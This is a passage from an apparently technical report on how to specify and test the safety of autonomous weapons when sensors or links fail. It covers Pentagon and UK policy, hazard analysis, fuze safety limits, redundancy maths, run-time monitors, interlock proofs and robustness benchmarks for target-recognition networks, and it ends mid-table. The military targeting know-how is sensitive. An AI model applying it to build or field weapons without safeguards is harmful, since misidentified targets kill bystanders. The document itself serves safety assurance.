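The new wording is weaker, as critics say, but no test campaign could have met the old standard literally. A confidence standard can be stricter in practice if it comes with numbers. For example, a programme might have to show with 95% confidence that a gun with failed IFF equipment would engage fewer than 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft. The directive gives neither a confidence level nor a rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and Scharre expects this to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon must be. Public documents contain no such threshold for targeting errors.

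The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of a weapon. For the AI parts, the matching duty is to write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI strategy. In many new targeting systems, the AI part is the software that recognises targets, which fog and false signals affect directly. Somebody therefore has to turn general principles, such as reliability within a defined use, into measurable limits for that software. The Pentagon division that helps to teach the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, KJZZ reports.

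The 2023 directive also changed which errors count as unintended engagements. The 2012 version defined them by the damage to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the 2023 version refers to force used "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that this leaves out harm to bystanders. A Pentagon official said the aim was to broaden the definition. The fear seems overstated, because the new definition also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Testers still need to agree in advance how to score a shot that lands in an empty field beside a house because the weapon relied on a stale track.

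### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials check that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, and that the test plans are proportionate to the harm an unintended engagement could do. Before fielding, they must also verify that someone will monitor changes in the "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures, so the review explicitly covers sensor data. However, this monitoring is a task for an organisation, and the directive does not require run-time software that would catch a frozen frame within a second.

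An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to put it outside the original approval. A new form of jamming could therefore require a new review even if the weapon has not changed.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review but must still meet the testing rules and the duty to stop or ask. They include semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defences of crewed sites and platforms, and supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles from attack by other equipment. Scharre points out that the 2012 exemption applied only where people were with the weapon and could shut it down by hand. He also notes that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack.

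Operators supervise a gun on an uncrewed boat through a data link. If jamming cuts that link, the gun can keep selecting and engaging targets, but nobody can stop it. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, even after a failure. This definition suggests that the gun should stop engaging targets when it loses the link. The directive does not state this explicitly, though, and a programme could argue that a brief loss of contact is tolerable while the boat is under attack.

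The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 rules, the three reviewing officials requested the waiver, and it could not cover the legal review. Now any one of four officials can request it. The waiver clause no longer excludes legal review, but a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover still requires the services to conduct one. The testing rules also still apply after a waiver, but the senior officials do not check whether the tests were adequate.

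It is unclear how often these procedures have been used. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. In January 2023 another official declined to comment on individual systems.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. Searches of public reporting up to early December found neither a new version nor a report of one. The department may have issued an update without publishing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for the command to begin initial operation by October 2027 but does not mention the directive.

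The memorandum suggests the standard a revision would have to meet. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to assure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.

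That definition of robustness covers degraded inputs, but it suits fail-operational design better than fail-safe design. A missile that abandons its attack when its seeker fails may be responding correctly, but it has not maintained its performance, so a missile that attacks anyway could look more robust. The definition of controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, favours fail-safe design, because no one can correct a weapon that continues without a link. A revised directive would have to specify which property takes priority when a sensor or link fails.

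The memorandum also ordered a classified annex and, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national security AI, with publication only where appropriate. Any numerical limits might be in documents the public cannot read.

The defense secretary's counter-drone memo of September 2026 also limits repeat safety reviews, according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Once a service has reviewed a system's safety in a given configuration and role, it may do so again only after a "material change" that brings new risk. Officials can give interim approval when testing supports a low or manageable risk, and legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the necessary information. The memo does not authorise compromises on safety, but whether a system can be reviewed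 again depends on what counts as a "material change". Moving a counter-drone gun to an airfield with heavy radio interference may leave the system and its purpose unchanged while making its data much worse. The secretary issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

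The doctrine approved in April 2026 guides how commanders choose and approve targets but sets no design requirements for weapons. According to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried, it foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

Bloomberg's account mentions no rule for failed sensors or links. Its most relevant passage suggests that AI could check target data by comparing it across several platforms. This would help if one drone's camera had frozen and another's still worked, but not if both drones took their position from the same false satellite signal, because their wrong reports would agree.

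In reply, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing practice, which the directive does not require. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already rejected a misreading of the 2012 version, after a US colonel said it required a person to authorise each engagement. Test plans should not assume that an operator will be there to catch a bad track unless the weapon's own requirements guarantee one.

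### British rules and legal review

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers military AI in general and implements ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. The reliability principle requires a system to perform within acceptable parameters, and teams must keep reviewing and testing those parameters as the system learns or moves into new settings. This requirement applies to degraded inputs, since a desert dust storm is a new setting for a camera system trained in Europe. Each project decides which parameters are acceptable.

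Britain also has a treaty duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break international law. The United States is not a party to the protocol and conducts legal reviews under its own directives.

Lawyers usually assess a weapon in its normal or expected use, and a state does not have to foresee every possible misuse. The review might therefore leave out a rare memory defect, but it should cover jamming, because any force that expects to fight a capable enemy must expect to be jammed. Reviewers need test data on what the weapon does when its inputs are jammed, which clear-weather trials do not provide. Article 36 sets no numerical limit. It also does not oblige states to publish their findings, so outsiders can seldom tell what evidence the lawyers saw.

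### The UN draft and the absence of a number

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of governmental experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any single state can block a text. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that more than 70 countries considered a new treaty necessary, while the United States opposed negotiating one. Tan wrote in July 2026 that the talks had made only modest progress, partly because states disagree about how to define the weapons.

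In 2025, the draft included limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. It also referred to mechanisms for a weapon to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Such a mechanism, like Brimstone's self-destruct setting, can limit the harm when a sensor stops working, but not when the weapon misidentifies a target.

States have agreed on maximum failure rates under the same convention. Its amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, requires that no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup that deactivates the mine, no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. A manufacturer can test whether its mines meet these limits by activating a large sample and counting the failures after 30 and 120 days.

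Targeting errors are harder to count, because their rate depends on what is near the weapon and which inputs have failed. A single limit for every weapon would make little sense, because a ship's gun and a tank-hunting missile face such different losses. A rule could still require each programme to state its own error rates under named faults and the operational profile on which they are based. As far as public documents show, the US and British rules and the UN draft do not require this.

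## Hazard analysis, redundancy and formal proof

Engineers can look for dangerous faults in a weapon's design before anyone builds it, and can consider events too rare or too dangerous to stage on a test range. Their conclusions may not hold if they describe the weapon inaccurately or miss something that can go wrong.

### Three analyses of a stale track

In the earlier example of a weapon that watches a road through a camera on a mast, the designers might address the hazard "weapon released on a stale track" by adding an age check. The camera timestamps each image when sending it, and the check blocks the shot if the latest timestamp is more than half a second old.

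In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start by listing the weapon's parts. For each part, they record the ways it can fail, how each failure would affect the weapon and what would detect it.

| Part | Failure | Effect | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Stops sending images | Tracker coasts | Age check |
| Camera memory | Repeats an old image | Track stands still | Nothing |
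| Video link | Delivers images two seconds late | Track lags behind the vehicle | Age check |
| Age check | Sticks on "fresh" | None while images are fresh | Nothing |

The entry for the camera memory shows that the camera time-stamps each image after it leaves the memory, so an old image goes out with a new time. At this stage, the designers can fix the flaw by changing a drawing.

FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, which is its main weakness. A late image alone is harmless because the age check catches it, and a stuck age check alone has no effect. If both occur, the weapon fires at a position the vehicle has left.

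Fault tree analysis is better at finding such combinations. Engineers start from the hazard and trace back the events that could produce it, joining them with AND where all must occur and OR where any one is enough. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing, explains that the probabilities of independent events multiply at an AND, but roughly add at an OR only when they are small. For example, adding the chances of heads for three tossed coins would give a 150% chance of at least one head.

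Suppose that in any one engagement the link delivers late images with probability 0.004 and the memory repeats an image with probability 0.001. The tracker then receives old data with a probability of about 0.005. If the age check fails one time in 100, the tree gives a probability of 0.005 × 0.01, or 50 stale-track shots per million engagements.

That result is wrong because the age check never catches a repeated image. The correct sum is 0.004 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1, or 1,040 per million, which is about 21 times as high. The analysts multiplied correctly but assumed that the check worked equally well against both faults. Redington warns that no list of failures is complete and that safety depends on the quality of the assumptions. He cites a network that failed intermittently for over two years because of a landscaping crew.

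Analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find unsafe commands rather than broken parts. They draw the weapon as a set of controllers, with the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. The analysts then consider four ways each command could be unsafe.

| Command problem | "Release" | "Abort" |
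|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A real threat gets through | An attack continues after the target has gone |
| Given when unsafe | The weapon fires at an old position | A missile turns away over a village |
| Wrong time or order | The shot leaves before the age check finishes | The command arrives too late for the missile to turn |
| Wrong duration | A gun keeps firing after its target has left | A munition resumes its dive before a new image arrives |

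For each unsafe command, the analysts work out how a controller could give it, even when no part is broken. For example, a software update might add image stabilisation inside the camera, which then holds each picture for 0.8 seconds before timestamping it. The stabiliser, the timestamp and the age check would all meet their specifications, yet every track would be 0.8 seconds old. A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second would then be 12 metres from where the weapon aims. An FMEA could easily miss this because no part has failed.

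STPA produces no probabilities, so it cannot show that a weapon meets a numerical limit. It also covers only what is in the diagram, so analysts who leave out the stabiliser will not find its delay. A programme that must demonstrate a failure rate still needs a fault tree, but it should do the STPA first, because a tree cannot include a cause that nobody has identified.

### How MIL-STD-882E sets the rigour

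US weapons programmes manage hazards under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). The Pentagon's September 2023 amendment, Change 1, added civilian harm to the risks that programmes should consider. Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the plan behind the change called for features such as a pre-planned abort after launch.

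A full revision of the standard has been under discussion for years. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a working group had found 62 gaps in it, but that revision F still needed approval. The Department of the Air Force's safety supplement of 1 May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still cites revision E.

For hardware, the standard combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. Engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software in the same way, according to a passage of the standard quoted by LDRA, which makes software testing tools. A program does not wear out, and it gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hazard.

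Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, sets out the procedure. Engineers identify a hazard and its severity, place the software in one of five control categories, and read a criticality index from a matrix. An index of 1 calls for the most work. A hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity levels, and the matrix then gives these values:

| Control category | Role of the software | Index for a catastrophic hazard |
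|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls the hazardous function with no assured chance for anyone to step in | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Needs another controller to complete the command, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | 3 |
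| No safety impact | Has no control over the hazard and supplies no safety information | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 requires the same work except the code analysis. If a programme does not complete the index 1 work, it must rate the hazard as high risk.

A weapon's category can change when its inputs degrade. A programme might classify its software as redundant and fault tolerant because an operator must approve each shot and several checks guard against a bad track. If the operator's screen and all the checks use the same frozen camera, they are not independent, and the lower category is not justified. Engineers should therefore choose the category for the worst credible state of the sensors.

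The index sets how much work is required, but completing that work does not establish a failure rate. Code analysis is also less useful for a neural network than for ordinary software, because the code that runs a network can be short and correct even when the millions of numbers learned in training cause it to mistake a tractor for a tank.

### States, modes and learning

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) applies these methods to uncrewed systems. It is guidance, but programmes that depart from it should record their reasons. The guide uses "state" for the condition of the system and "mode" for the way people are using it. "Weapons armed" is a safe state when the system is engaging a target, but an unsafe one during transport. Analysts therefore have to assess each state together with the modes in which it can occur.

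Several precepts apply to bad data. Operators should treat a system as unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state. Designers should prevent hazardous transitions between states, and a safety-significant failure should move the system into a safe state chosen in advance. For the camera on the mast, the designers would have to decide before fielding the weapon which safe state it should enter when its image is too old, and then show that it enters that state.

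A system that learns in use is harder to analyse because it can create states, and even modes, that nobody has examined. The guide recommends that operators be able to switch learning off, and that newly learned behaviour not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. A network that stops learning before fielding avoids the problem of new states, but it can still fail on images unlike those in its training set. The guide lists differences between training data and mission data as a separate concern.

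### What makes one in a million credible for a fuze

Fuzes, which set off a munition's warhead and must keep it from exploding too early, have numerical safety limits that targeting software lacks. *MIL-STD-1316E* allows the safety system to fail in no more than one fuze in a million before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence. For munitions fired from a tube, the limit on failures that let the fuze arm is one in 10,000 before the munition leaves the tube and one in 1,000 from then until it is a safe distance away. Revision F replaced this edition in 2017, but Redington's 2024 briefing gives the same limits.

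The figure goes back to a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army weapons centre. *The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited* (Gladstone, 2003) quotes the minutes. The engineers wanted a reasonable chance that nobody would die while the army fired its whole stockpile of an item. They noted that with two independent safety features, each could fail once in 2,500 and the fuze would still meet a rate of one in five million. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 6.25 million.

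No programme could fire enough fuzes to measure such a rate directly, so the claim depends on each safety feature being simple enough to test and on the two features being independent. In many artillery fuzes, one lock opens under the acceleration of firing and another under the spin of the shell in flight. A dropped shell receives a brief shock but does not spin thousands of times a minute. Engineers can measure how much force opens each lock, and normal handling does not come close to producing both conditions.

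The standard also protects this independence by requiring designers to isolate a fuze's safety features from the munition's other functions, according to *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012). If designers cannot isolate a component that enables those features, the component and its software must also meet the fuze standard.

Target recognition lacks the physical basis of a fuze's safety lock, which responds to forces that engineers can measure. A recognition network responds to the whole image, so its error rate changes with fog, camouflage and the mix of vehicles on the road, and no single figure describes it. Every copy of a network has the same flaws, and two networks trained on similar images may make the same mistake. An enemy can also alter what the camera sees far more easily than the forces on a shell as it leaves the barrel.

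Fuze engineers put little trust in software. Redington explains that under Army guidance, analysts can assign software logic a failure probability close to 100%. The design can still pass if a reliable hardware barrier would also have to fail before anyone came to harm. If analysts likewise assume that target recognition is always wrong, the remaining barriers are physical limits such as a restricted firing arc or a maximum range. These limit where the weapon can strike, but within that area it could still hit a tractor instead of a tank, even if its fuze worked correctly.

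### Redundant sensors and common causes

Designers often add sensors so that one failure does not disable the weapon. Suppose a weapon has three, each fails with probability p = 0.001 during a mission, and two must work and agree before it can fire. The arrangement fails if at least two sensors fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million, which is over 300 times better than a single sensor.

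Sensors on the same weapon share power supplies, software, weather and enemies. A common way to account for this is to assume that a share β of each sensor's failures comes from causes that disable all three together. The probability of losing the majority is then roughly

βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

With β = 5%, common causes contribute 50 in a million and independent failures about 2.7, for a total of about 53. The risk is almost 18 times what it would be if all failures were independent, even though only one failure in 20 is shared.

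| Share of failures with a common cause | Loss of majority per million missions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 5% | 53 |
| 20% | 202 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing and 5% of those failures have a cause shared by all the sensors (β = 5%), shared causes alone give a 50-in-a-million chance that they all fail together. Using different kinds of sensor can reduce β, but the benefit depends on the fault. A camera and a radar may share few hardware defects, but a clock fault could still disable both if they rely on the same clock. β also depends on the weather and may be 5% on a clear day but far higher in fog.

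Deliberate interference, such as a false satellite signal that misleads every sensor at once, is even harder to include in the formula. The formula also treats silent and wrong sensors the same, even though two silent sensors stop the weapon from firing, while two that agree on a false position can outvote the correct one and cause an unintended engagement.

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide tells designers to minimise common-cause failures that create high or serious risks, but the precept itself sets no value for β. A programme that claims a low β should name the shared causes it considered and give the evidence that it removed them.

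### Run-time assurance

IDA, a US defence research institute, argues that normal testing cannot cover every decision an autonomous system might face. Run-time assurance reduces how much engineers have to verify. A complex controller runs the system while a simpler monitor checks whether the controller's behaviour stays within limits. When the controller is about to exceed them, the monitor hands control to a simple backup. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, so they do not have to prove that the controller is always right.

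The Department of Defense guide cites a standard of this type for uncrewed aircraft, ASTM F3269-17. It also proposes "deterministic checkpoints", where an operator or verified software can review a planned action. In a supervised system, the operator or software can stop the action, while in a semi-autonomous system the action cannot proceed without their approval.

The monitor has to step in early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a loitering munition flies straight towards the edge of its permitted area at 40 metres a second. The monitor checks its position every half second, so the munition travels 20 metres between checks. If its tightest turn has a radius of 150 metres, it needs another 150 metres to turn round. Its measured position may also be wrong by up to 30 metres, so the monitor must order the turn at least 200 metres before the edge. That margin covers only the expected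 position error, so the munition can still cross the edge if a false satellite signal causes a larger one.

Run-time assurance also needs a safe backup action, which a ship's gun lacks when a missile is seconds away. In that situation, run-time assurance can enforce the default that commanders chose, but that default is still unsafe.

Experiments have to establish how often monitors detect bad data. The more basic design requirement is that the monitor have a data source separate from the tracker's. If both read the same frozen image, the monitor may approve the shot for the same reason the tracker recommended it.

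### Formal proof of a firing interlock

An interlock is a part of the weapon that blocks the release signal unless certain conditions hold. It can be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it follows its rules. They write the interlock as a set of states and permitted steps, and then state a property such as:

> In no reachable state is the release signal on while the invalid-data flag is set.

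A program called a model checker can search every state an interlock can reach. An interlock with 20 on-off variables has at most about a million states, which a computer can examine quickly. If the property fails, the model checker produces a sequence of steps that violates it. For example, the interlock might check the flag and send the release signal 50 milliseconds later, even though bad data set the flag in between. Ordinary tests could miss such a narrow window for years.

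A successful proof covers every sequence in the model, which no test campaign can do. But it does not rule out a shot when a fault leaves the flag unset. If the camera repeats an old image with a new time stamp, the image passes the age check, the flag stays unset and the interlock permits the shot without violating the proved property.

Suppose data are bad in 1,000 of every million engagements and the monitor sets the flag in 800 of them. The proof rules out a release in those 800 cases, provided the hardware matches the model, but offers no protection in the other 200. A programme that reported only that its interlock was "formally verified" would omit the most important figure, the 20% of bad-data cases that the monitor misses.

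Designers can narrow the gap by making the interlock require evidence that the data are good. The image sensor could number each picture in sequence before it enters the memory, and the interlock could permit a shot only if the number had advanced within the last half second. A repeated picture would carry the same number, so the weapon would hold fire without having to diagnose the fault. The railway signal that needs a current to show green works on the same principle. The interlock could also detect the stabiliser's delay if it had a record of when the sensor issued each number. Numbering would not help with fog, a false target or any other fault that affects the picture before the sensor captures it.

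Proofs about the recognition network are more limited. For some networks, engineers can prove that small changes to the pixels of a given image will not alter its classification. They cannot prove that the network recognises every truck, because they have no exact specification of what counts as one. Even a proof about the interlock may not hold if a corrupted memory cell breaks its assumptions, which is one reason to combine formal methods with fault injection.

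### Assurance cases and their critics

An assurance case joins these pieces of evidence into one argument. It begins with a claim about the weapon, divides the claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the camera on the mast, the main claim might be that the weapon fires on an image more than half a second old in fewer than 1 in 10,000 engagements. The case could support it as follows:

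| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The interlock blocks a shot when the counter stops | Formal proof | Does the hardware match the model? |
| A repeated image always repeats the counter | FMEA and fault injection | Is there a fault nobody injected? |
| The image and the clock do not fail together | Common-cause analysis | Do they share a power supply? |
| The assumed fault rates apply in service | Test and maintenance records | Will the weapon go somewhere hotter or dustier? |

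When the argument is set out like this, a reviewer can see how the proof depends on the camera and which assumptions have little support. Those links would be harder to see in a folder of separate test reports.

Critics, including Leveson, object that the people who write an assurance case usually need it to succeed. These writers start with the claim that the system is safe and then look for evidence to support it, so confirmation bias may lead them to overlook evidence against it.

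In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and was lost over Afghanistan, killing fourteen people. The aircraft type had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it contained errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for about 30 years.

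The objection is strong, but it applies more to how people write and review a case than to the format. Analysts can also build a fault tree to reach the number they need. Reviewers outside the programme can reduce this risk if they have full access to the design and the authority to reject a claim. US fuze review boards offer a model. Redington says they require intimate knowledge of how a fuze works and allow no secret parts.

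A programme can also agree before testing which results would defeat its case. For the weapon on the mast, it could accept that a single shot after a repeated image would disprove the claim about the counter. If that happened, the designers would have to change the weapon or weaken the claim, whatever the other evidence showed.

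## Experiments on target recognition with corrupted or missing data

Engineers cannot prove that a recognition network will still find a truck through fog or a dirty lens, so researchers test it on degraded data and measure how far its accuracy falls. Some also check whether the system detects the fall, for example through lower confidence scores or an alarm from a separate monitor. For a weapon, this matters at least as much as accuracy, because a system that detects its own poor performance can hold fire or ask an operator.

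Most of the data come from driving, rescue drones and ordinary photographs, though a few experiments use military vehicles. Nearly all the experiments test the recognition software without the decision logic or the weapon.

### How corruption benchmarks work

A corruption benchmark starts with a set of clean, labelled test images. Software adds one kind of damage at a time, such as noise, blur or fog, at several strengths, and the network processes every damaged copy. The labels stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the damage. ImageNet-C, which many later benchmarks imitate, has 15 types of corruption at five severities, as *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) traces how researchers extended the method to object detection, driving scenes and infrared images.

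The usual summary score is the mean performance under corruption:

mPC = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

where P₁ is the score under the first corruption and N is the number of corruptions. The mean can hide a total failure. A detector that scores 60% under all 15 corruptions has the same mPC as one that scores 90% under ten of them and zero under the other five. An enemy who could cause any of those five would defeat the second detector every time.

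Mean performance under corruption (mPC) gives every corruption equal weight, however often each occurs, so it does not measure the failure rate in service. The severity levels are also partly arbitrary, because designers usually choose them to run from mild to severe without matching them to measured weather.

### Cameras and infrared sensors

In the preprint *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that search drone photographs for missing people. They applied nine corruptions, including smoke, dust and rain, at three severities. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, since a crew in the field could not retune the software whenever the weather changed. Both authors were in high school, and they released their code and results.

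On one of the two image sets, rain reduced the detectors' recall, the share of people they found, by at most 11%. Cutting the light to 4.5% of its original level, which is closer to dusk than to darkness, reduced recall to zero for all three detectors on both sets. Lowering the detection threshold would not have helped, because a measure that does not depend on the threshold also collapsed. On 300 real night-time drone images, detection software found only 2 of 759 people, which suggests that the failure was not just an effect of darkening the images artificially.

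Training on milder darkness raised recall by 0.06 to 0.19 at the darkest artificial level but did not help with the real night images. At the highest severity, smoke and dust left images with almost the same contrast, but one detector found 39% of people through the smoke and 6% through the dust. A tester therefore cannot assume that a weapon that works in one kind of haze will work in another.

Infrared cameras record heat and work in the dark. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) applied 14 corruptions to infrared street images of pedestrians. They took a detector trained on ordinary photographs and adapted it to infrared in several ways. The scores below are average precision, which rewards a detector for finding people without raising false alarms. A detection counts if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

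| How the detector was adapted | Clean images | Mean of 14 corruptions | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained throughout | 93.7 | 56.4 | 0.0 |
| Only the final layers retrained | 91.8 | 71.0 | 51.5 |
| Original and retrained weights averaged | 96.1 | 75.1 | 10.6 |

The averaged version has the best scores in the first two columns, so a buyer who looked only at those would choose it. Under low contrast it nearly fails, while the version with the lowest clean score keeps over half its accuracy. Some of the corruptions are unrealistic for infrared, because painting snow onto a picture does not reproduce the effect of snow on a heat image. Low contrast is more plausible, since a vehicle and the ground beneath it can reach nearly the same temperature around dawn and dusk, although the benchmark's highest severity may exaggerate the effect.

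### Military vehicle datasets

Public results on military vehicles often show accuracy near 99% because the test images closely resemble the training images. One widely used infrared dataset, recorded in 2006, comes from the US Army's night vision laboratory. Drivers took each vehicle round a 100-metre circle in the desert at 10 miles an hour while cameras filmed from one to five kilometres away. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the backgrounds barely change and successive frames are almost identical. Another infrared dataset has only 461 pairs of images, according to *FDCT* (2025).

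In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on four vehicle types from the Army collection at distances of up to 2.5 kilometres. It scored 99.6% on other frames from the same distances, but only 37.7% at three kilometres, 500 metres beyond its training range. At that distance, it scored highest on the T-72 tank (62.2%) and lowest on the pickup truck (16.3%). This is a bad pattern for a weapon, because the pickup is the vehicle most likely to be civilian.

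Radar recognition has a similar problem. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes from many points along an aircraft's path into an image of the ground. The standard public test for recognising vehicles in such images, MSTAR, covers ten types of military vehicle, and networks have scored about 99% on it for years. In a single-author preprint, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the centre of every image, where the vehicle stands, and trained and tested a network on the narrow frame of ground that was left. The network still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Training and test images share the same background, so a network can learn to recognise the ground.

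Shaya then used a newer collection of images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five settings. A network trained on images from two simple settings scored 96.8% on other images from those settings, but only 22.8% on images from the three cluttered ones. Removing the background raised the lower score to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar backgrounds had caused some of the errors. These errors occurred without any sensor failure or enemy interference. The usual corruption test on MSTAR, used in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), adds random noise to the images and would not reveal this weakness.

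Gaps in the training data also reduce accuracy. Radar images change with the angle from which the aircraft looks down, and Shaya found that accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. In another test, all but a few vehicle types had training images from the test angle. Accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images, because the network assigned most of them to types it had learned from that angle. A military library with many images of enemy tanks from every direction but few of local farm vehicles could lead a network to label tractors as tanks in the same way.

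### Losing one of two sensors

Many self-driving systems combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and designers might expect either sensor to compensate if the other fails. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) tested this on recorded drives by deleting all the data from one sensor. The table gives mean average precision (average precision averaged over ten types of object) for four of the detectors tested.

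| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar lost | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |

BEVFusion detects almost nothing after its lidar fails, even though its six cameras still work. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) retrained the same detector and found the same collapse, with its detection score falling from 66.9 to 1.1. The software combines camera and lidar data early, then passes the result to later layers that were trained only with both sensors working. A fault tree that treats the system as failed only when both sensors fail would be wrong for this detector, since losing the lidar is enough.

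Training can reduce the dependence. MoME has separate decoders for camera data, lidar data and both together, and was trained with one sensor or the other removed at random. Essl and colleagues trained one shared network on all three combinations. It scored 20.0 on cameras alone and 64.5 on lidar alone, with no loss when both worked.

Training with missing sensors did little to improve detection when data arrived at the wrong time. Essl and colleagues shifted the camera and lidar streams out of step at three severities and measured a combined detection score with a maximum of 1. The original BEVFusion fell from 0.70 on clean data to 0.47 at the highest severity, and so did the retrained version. Late data is closer than missing data to the frozen and delayed images that make a weapon's track stale.

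Some newer work treats corrupted sensor data as a separate problem from missing data. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) adds small modules that adapt the corrupted data before the sensor streams merge, and reports better robustness without retraining the detector. *SARFusion* (2026) criticizes many robust fusion methods for concentrating on corruptions defined in advance. Good results on known faults are weak evidence of how a system will handle a new one.

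The percentages do not apply to weapons, which more often combine radar with infrared or visible cameras, but the mechanism probably does because it depends on how a network learns to use two inputs. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also found larger losses from corrupted lidar than from corrupted cameras, so testers should identify the sensor a targeting network relies on most and test its failure first.

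### Confidence and abstention

A weapon whose target recognition sometimes fails could hold fire, abort or ask an operator when its confidence is low. This works only if its confidence falls when its accuracy does.

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, and likewise at other levels. To measure this, testers sort its answers into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

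ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and n is the total.

The risk-coverage curve shows the effect of abstention by plotting the error rate among the cases the system accepts (risk) against the share of cases it accepts (coverage). Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk.

Suppose a recogniser classifies 1,000 vehicles as military or civilian and abstains when its confidence is below 0.95. The table gives invented results for clear weather, fog, and a camera defect that smooths away the details distinguishing civilian trucks from military ones.

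| Confidence band (average) | Clear weather | Fog | Camera defect |
|---|---|---|---|
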